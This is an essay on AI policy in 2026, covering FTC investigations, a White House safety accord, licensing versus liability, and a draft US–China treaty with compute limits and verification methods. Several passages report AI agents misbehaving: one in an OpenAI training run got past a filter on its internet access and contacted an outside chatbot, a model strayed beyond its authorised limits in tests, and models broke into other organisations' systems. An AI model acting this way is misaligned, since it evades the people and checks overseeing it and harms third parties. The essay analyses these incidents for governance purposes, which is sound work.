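On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News. By early December the agency had announced no case against either company over the incidents, and neither had publicly faced a fine or a criminal charge over them.

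Consumer protection law fits this case poorly. It works well if a company told customers that its safeguards were stronger than they were, which may be why the FTC wants marketing materials. But Hugging Face was harmed by an attack, and no advertisement had misled it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC could try to apply the same reasoning to a company that failed to contain its own agents.

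Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day the FTC sent its demands. They accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, and their complaint is unrelated to the hacking.

The White House responded with a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force is due to report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, and will examine, among other things, whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* says that the group has set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure,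 and law enforcement and accountability.

Curi says the Force had already announced an industry-wide mandate to report and repair incidents immediately. This was probably not a legal requirement, because a week later Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration. Trahan complained that Congress had not authorised the task force.

The Justice Department created its own AI task force in November. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the task force will pursue foreign actors and fraudsters who compromise or misuse American AI. That protects developers from thieves and may deter criminal users, but it does little to restrain developers.

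### What voluntary commitments add

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

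Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators question how strict or clear the controls are. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

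At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies settled on dates instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January.

If the companies keep to those dates, their audits will begin a year before the ones in Illinois. The accord also covers training, which the state laws barely address. But companies face no penalty for missing a date, and they choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois will also let developers choose and pay their auditors, but its law sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires developers to publish the findings.

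A developer's promise can gain legal force in other ways. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The EU can accept a developer's offer to reduce a risk and make the offer binding. The FTC could call a false public promise deceptive.

The weakness of California's approach is that a developer can rewrite its framework. SB 53 allows material changes but requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

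OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with its legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond them. Lehane says the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. If that promise appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, California might be unable to fine the company for breaking it.

### Why OpenAI paused anyway

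OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 without a legal order. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

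Practical need explains part of this. OpenAI's containment had failed, and continuing without repairs could have led to another break-in. The company also had reason to fear the consequences of a second attack. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they direct in hacking tests cause harm, and the government had taken Anthropic's best models offline in June. Customers and staff may also have mattered, but nobody outside the company can say how much each pressure contributed.

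The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. But it came days after a real incident, so it isn't strong evidence that a company would hold back a profitable model when nothing had recently gone wrong. The delay to the product line was also short, as AISI had finished testing the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

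In February, without such an incident, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before it had to act on it, because competition made pausing alone look like a disadvantage. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. At both companies, the known pauses followed failures that outsiders could see, and relying on that pattern is a poor way to prevent a failure that nobody would survive.

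### Licensing or liability

A licensing system would require a developer to get official approval before it trained, used or released a model above some level of danger. Governments already require approval for new drugs and passenger aircraft. The main advantage is that a regulator can step in before a model causes harm. A court can award damages after a hospital network goes down, but it can't undo any deaths, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A licence could also cover a developer's internal use of a model, which a customer's lawsuit would rarely reveal.

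The Center for American Progress calls Trump's "voluntary" testing programme a de facto licensing regime. Dean Ball reached a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. He would rather have a civilian agency, CAISI, do the testing mostly in the open, because secrecy makes it easier for testing to turn into a permit system.

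This strengthens the argument for a written law, though it doesn't settle whether officials should be able to block a release at all. If they can do so without one, a developer is better off with a law that sets published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal.

The first argument for relying on existing law is that developers are responsible for what their products do. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Liability gives developers a reason to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of, and officials don't have to predict which model will cause harm. A duty to report incidents would give courts and other companies the facts they need. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the signing of the accord to praise working with AI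 companies over regulating them.

Ferguson also warns that companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. The Next Web similarly criticizes OpenAI's call for mandatory national testing and incident reporting, because a large company already does most of what OpenAI proposed, while a smaller one would need a new department. OpenAI answers that the rules should apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable models. That would reduce the problem, but a company about to join that group would still face the cost.

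Liability works best when the victim can identify who caused the harm and the company responsible can pay for it. Hugging Face could identify who was responsible once OpenAI had traced the attack. A hospital that criminals attacked with help from an AI model might never learn which model they used, and the developer would blame the criminals. If they used an altered open-weight model, a lawsuit would be harder still. Existing law is also unclear on whether a developer is guilty of hacking when its agent breaks into a system without being told to. The Super Intelligence Force is considering how liability law applies, and the first court rulings could take years.

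The incidents of 2026 mostly support better reporting and clearer liability, because the harm was limited, the developers were identifiable, and earlier notice would have helped the victims. Adding near misses to SB 53's definition of an incident would take little effort, and OpenAI has already asked for part of that change. Tying the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, would also help.

These measures are inadequate for a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people. There is a good case for a narrow power to stop the few developers at the frontier from training, internally using or releasing a model when independent tests find a specific danger. Any order to stop should come with written reasons and a quick appeal. Requiring a licence for every large model would be harder to justify today. The EU's team of 36 would struggle to examine each one properly, and a rushed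 approval could reassure the public without making the model any safer.

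## Enforcing limits between states

A law that lets officials stop a developer works only where those officials have authority. If the United States alone stopped its developers, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If China stopped as well, a company in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

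Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett, wrote a 15-article draft treaty that is meant to bind every country. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they fear it would wipe out humanity. (The Trump administration uses the term more broadly.) The draft is useful even to someone who doubts that danger, since other international limits on training would need many of the same controls.

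### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, with themselves as its first members. A technical body under the council would keep records, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Either country could veto its decisions.

The draft limits training by the number of operations a run uses:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
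- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Above 10^24, the draft prohibits training.
- For models that already exist, it prohibits further training above 10^23.

The prohibition proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run. They chose a low limit because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

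Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is about 47 times the 16-H100 threshold. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but inspectors would monitor them. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

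By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore do modest training but would struggle to reach the prohibited level.

Better methods would let a developer achieve more with the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover new ways of training general models, training spread across distant sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, though research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think officials could enforce the rules by interviewing the leading companies' technical staff and tracking their jobs, because there are only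 about 5,000 of them. Such monitoring would be more likely to expose a large secret project than a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

A country that suspected another of a violation would ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. The council could then order a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

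The council must agree unanimously to a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this serious flaw by giving both countries all the technical body's records and leaving their intelligence agencies free to investigate.

The draft agreement would also leave today's dangerous abilities in place, because people could keep running existing models, including the open-weight ones that criminals use, and could retrain them on a small scale. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its own biology filter using about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/800 of the level at which monitoring starts. The agreement might stop models from getting much better at hacking, but hospitals would still have to defend themselves against the existing ones.

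### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing work is what the country claims it is, and that the country has no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: on-chip records, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The MIRI draft uses most of these and adds a chip register and inspections.

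| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips a country has and where they are | Sales records exist, but no international register | Smuggled chips and old sales |
| On-chip records | What a chip has computed | Basic security features are common; versions secure enough for a treaty are not ready | The maker or owner might tamper with the chip |
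| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Needs development and testing | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Meters exist, but the analysis is unproven | A state could invent work that looks genuine |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Long used for nuclear sites, but not for AI under any treaty | States may refuse access to military sites |
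| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, training or research | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions in a country's account | Could start soon | People can lie |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Already in use | Hard to share without exposing sources |

Some of these methods would work best together. Suppose a data centre's operator declares that its chips spent a month answering users' questions. Inspectors could estimate from the centre's power use how much computing it did, then rerun a random sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results matched and the declared work accounted for the estimated total, little computing power would have been left for a secret training run.

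A fairly small sample could be enough. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors rerun k of them, the chance that they miss every false one is

(1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would miss all of them about 5% of the time. This assumes that a false record always fails when inspectors rerun it. Baker and colleagues list detecting work designed to fool such a check as an unsolved research problem.

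They believe each of the six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Barnett similarly says that early monitoring tools need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations to withstand attacks by a state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip security good enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their draft would require inspectors to stay in the data centres or the chips to be switched off.

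Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, whereas the MIRI draft sets its limit at 16. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. So a government could have good evidence that a rival had no secret frontier data centre while knowing little about its small clusters. How much that matters depends on what a small cluster can train.

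### How a limit on computing power erodes

If better training methods raise efficiency g-fold each year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today will take

10,000 ÷ g^t

chips after t years, assuming that the training run lasts equally long. It will fit on 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, after log(625) ÷ log(g) years.

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
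|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 1,100 | 5.9 years |
| 6-fold | About 280 | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold | About 3 | 1.6 years |

The rates Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Even the 3-fold rate leaves little time by the standards of arms control, since the 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

The estimates differ widely partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which examined how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The highest estimates compare finished models that reach the same score on tests of ability. A later model may reach that score with less computing because it had better training data, or because its developer distilled it from a larger model. The computing used to train the larger model isn't counted. It is also easier to match a known capability with little computing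 than to reach it first. Since many developers don't publish how much computing power they used, a few uncertain figures can change the result a lot.

The high estimates may overstate how quickly a treaty's limit would erode. With large training runs prohibited, developers would have no new large models to distil. All the estimates also come from years when thousands of people were free to look for better methods, and the draft would forbid that research.

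Still, the research restrictions would have to work extremely well. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The 10,000-chip capability would stay out of reach of a 16-chip cluster for 20 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 38% a year. One discovery could use up much of that allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about six years of progress at that rate.

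### What governments could lose for good

Barnett thinks 15 developments, including better training methods, could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He rates each by how hard it would be to reverse.

He considers four of them reversible: AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, a lack of credible punishment, and tricks that defeat chip monitoring. Leaders can change their minds, and engineers can repair a monitoring system.

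Barnett rates six developments as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, the spread of chip factories, methods for training one model across many small sites, and society's dependence on AI. The rating for untracked chips may be slightly too pessimistic, because chips usually last only a few years. If governments tracked all new production, a hidden stockpile would gradually lose its value. But a secret project might need the chips for only a few months.

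The other five are almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can erase knowledge of a more efficient training method or of a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power. The remaining three are training a dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can survive and copy itself without human help.

Training a dangerous model is on this list even if the developer never releases it, because no known method can prove that every copy has been deleted. An inspector can watch a developer erase a file but can't tell from this whether anyone copied it earlier. Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of uranium that entered a plant with the amount that came out, and a shortage suggests that someone took some. Copying a model leaves the original complete, so there is no shortage to find, and the copy gives off no radiation or heat. Even tamper-proof records of the training run might not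 rule out a hidden copy, because someone could have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use.

Once a model with dangerous capabilities exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, however small. Barnett therefore argues for stopping before anyone trains such a model, but nobody can say in advance which training run would produce it.

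The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he admits that the points of no return are unknown, so his advice to act early is more persuasive for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Tracking new chips costs little and helps with ordinary export controls. Prohibiting training at the level in the MIRI draft would be very expensive if the danger turned out smaller or further away than he thinks.

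### Punishing a violation

Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator expects to benefit anyway. If a state has a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than four times as large as the expected gain to deter it. No trade sanction could be large enough to deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

Trade measures are more useful against smaller violations and smaller countries. They helped bring countries into the agreement on ozone-depleting gases, but neither the United States nor China could cut off trade with the other without hurting itself. Both already use trade as leverage in other disputes. Their current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

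Denying chips to a violator is better targeted. The MIRI draft would normally refuse chip sales to countries outside the agreement, which would hurt any country that depends on imports. It would hurt China less, because China makes some of its own chips, and the United States least, because American companies design most of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. For example, the two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either option would give a rival considerable power over hospitals and banks that run on the same chips, and a hacker who took over the switches would have that power too.

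Sabotage could instead remove the benefit of cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes such a system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The three argue that major powers already have the means and motive to do this, so the threat needs no treaty.

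Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. A rival can see a data centre from space but can't see a new training method, and states haven't agreed which capability would justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply much of the missing information. Supporters add that an unclear threshold may make governments more careful, though it could also lead a nervous government to attack a harmless project.

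The effects may not last either. A developer can restore a damaged model from a copy and continue at another site. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Supporters can fairly reply that a delay is worth having and few investors would fund a project that rivals kept breaking.

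Escalation is the most serious problem. The draft's examples of force against weapons programmes are attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree beforehand on the order in which lesser measures would be used, and to build data centres away from cities. Building them there would save lives in a strike, but the country under attack still wouldn't know whether more missiles were coming.

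Deterrence by sabotage can also undermine verification. Inspections require countries to reveal where their data centres are, but the threat of attack encourages countries to hide or fortify them. The MIRI draft addresses this by making an undeclared cluster a violation in itself. It also calls on any country that uses force to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. These limits are useful if everyone still trusts the agreement, but they would matter less to a government that believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

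A major power can credibly threaten to secretly disrupt a rival's training run, because doing so is deniable and kills nobody. A threat to bomb the rival's data centre is much less credible, except perhaps when leaders think their country's survival is at stake.

### Where the US–China talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" and the American one uses "SI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Each government announced the channel in a single sentence that did not define "incident", so it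 is unclear whether either would have to report a case like the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

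Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

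The military pledge builds on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about human control of nuclear weapons. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer weighs a machine's recommendations or approves each one in a second.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mainly to share open-source AI and help developing countries use it, rather than to reduce training. The two governments still disagree about chip exports, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump and Xi expected to meet again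 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of the announced terms limits training, requires chips to be registered or allows inspections. They resemble the joint declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information at the start of a plan in the MIRI paper. Arms control has often begun this way, but many talks that started with such steps have gone no further.

### Whether a verifiable agreement is possible or desirable

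Sceptics of an agreement can cite problems that its supporters admit: small clusters are hard to find, nobody can prove that a model has been deleted, and much of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. Military sites are even harder to check, because a government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it has no secret AI project. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles, which are easier to recognise than a prohibited program running on a lawful chip.

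Others would oppose an agreement even if inspectors could enforce it. The United States would give up its lead, and everyone would lose the medicines and other benefits that better models might bring. Inspectors could steal commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, and the risk that governments would misuse powers to monitor computers and researchers. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks and risks. That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower.

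A related worry is that a treaty would restrain only the honest side. If one country complied and the other cheated without being caught, the cheater would gain an advantage and the danger would remain. This is a good reason to reject a treaty without verification, but a weaker objection to one limited to activities that each side can check.

The evidence on verification supports starting with an agreement to share information. The American and Chinese governments could exchange the locations and sizes of their largest data centres, give notice of very large training runs, and define the incidents they must report. Their intelligence agencies can probably already find sites with 10,000 or more chips, so each country could check the other's list against its own information. A large site missing from the list would be a warning, and getting that warning would not require either country to stop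 training models.

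## The politics of limiting a tool people use

A government that can enforce a limit on AI still has to adopt one and keep it in place. When the Commerce Department's order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, users lost access that night, and one company sued within two weeks. If the order also prevented an attack, such as one on a hospital, the people it protected don't know.

### Who pays for a limit

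Users, companies and investors feel the losses from a limit immediately and can say what they are. The people who benefit are dispersed and never learn that they escaped harm. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described the general problem that members of a large group contribute too little to a shared benefit, because each of them gets it whether or not they helped.

Suppose a limit would cost one developer $1 billion but save 300 million people an average of $10 each in losses from cyberattacks, or $3 billion in total. The developer could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the limit, while few people would write to a legislator over $10.

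The costs are also easier to measure. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

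Industry groups can estimate what AI rules would cost, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for the attacks those rules prevent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Lobbyists can quote the figure even though it depends on the group's own assumptions.

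Dependence is harder to measure than use. A survey may count both a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot and a hospital that has rebuilt its scheduling around one as users, but only the firm could stop tomorrow. A better measure would be how much work stops when a model becomes unavailable. The June shutdown was a poor test of this because Anthropic's older models kept running.

### Why a promise to act later is weak

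Governments often prefer to wait until a technology is clearly dangerous before restricting it. Barnett expects this to get harder as the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives come to rely on AI, and as investors fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

A simple model shows the problem. If a limit would prevent harm worth B, and the cost of imposing it starts at C and grows by a fraction g each year, the limit remains worth imposing for

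log(B ÷ C) ÷ log(1 + g)

years. With a benefit of 100, a starting cost of 40 and growth of 50% a year, that is about 2.3 years. After that, a government that weighed only costs and benefits would break its promise, even though the danger had not shrunk. If the danger grew faster than the dependence, waiting would make the promise easier to keep. Nobody has measured either rate.

Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Barnett suggests making restrictions less burdensome by letting people keep using existing models and restricting only the development of new ones. Current users would then lose little, but investors who had paid for the next generation of models would still object.

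Fear of a rival also discourages restraint. Dasdan (2025), in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers and states face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. Dasdan adds that repeated dealings can sustain restraint only if each side is patient and can see what the other is doing.

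The result depends on the scores. A country that scored racing alone 2 instead of 4, because it believed this would be dangerous even for the winner, would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Much of the disagreement about an arms race is therefore about how dangerous the technology is. President Trump made his own view plain in a September post, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report.

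### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, campaigned over AI rules. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state ones, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The fundraising totals in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and most of the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report.

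| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
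| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The $125 million total comes from the network's own accounting for late 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). But a filing by its main committee showed $50.3 million raised directly. Meta also started a separate super PAC, partly to oppose state rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

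Leading the Future's higher success rate (85% against 59%) is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is more informative. He lost in June even though his supporters at Public First had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Commentators nonetheless treated his defeat as proof of the industry's power.

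Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman, who had given $25 million earlier in the year, withdrew a planned donation of the same amount. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. According to HR NEWS, summarising The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

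Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Its early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, mentioned only investing in American technology, not AI, which suggests its strategists doubted that AI would win votes.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many had campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who won after attacking data centres. Voters in 43 cities also approved limits on building data centres.

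The votes on data centres are an exception, but one that fits Olson's theory. The people who might suffer from a model's hacking skills don't know who they are, whereas a data centre's neighbours can see the building and worry about their electricity bills. They are a small group with a lot at stake, which is unusual among people harmed by AI.

Even with the new majorities, blocking a law is easier than passing one, because opponents need the support of only a minority of senators. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and that the president could veto it.

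### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. The industry's first big attempt at preemption failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement declaring that federal regulation already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI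 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The pressure may have worked without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that a Republican's bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

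In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators objected. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed reversing that clause so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive.

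The industry's argument for uniform rules has some merit. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, said some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also warned that conflicting rules hurt small companies most. Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

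In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal to suspend state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. Schruers's examples support replacing conflicting rules with a good federal one, but they don't support that proposal.

### What people say when a limit has a price

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

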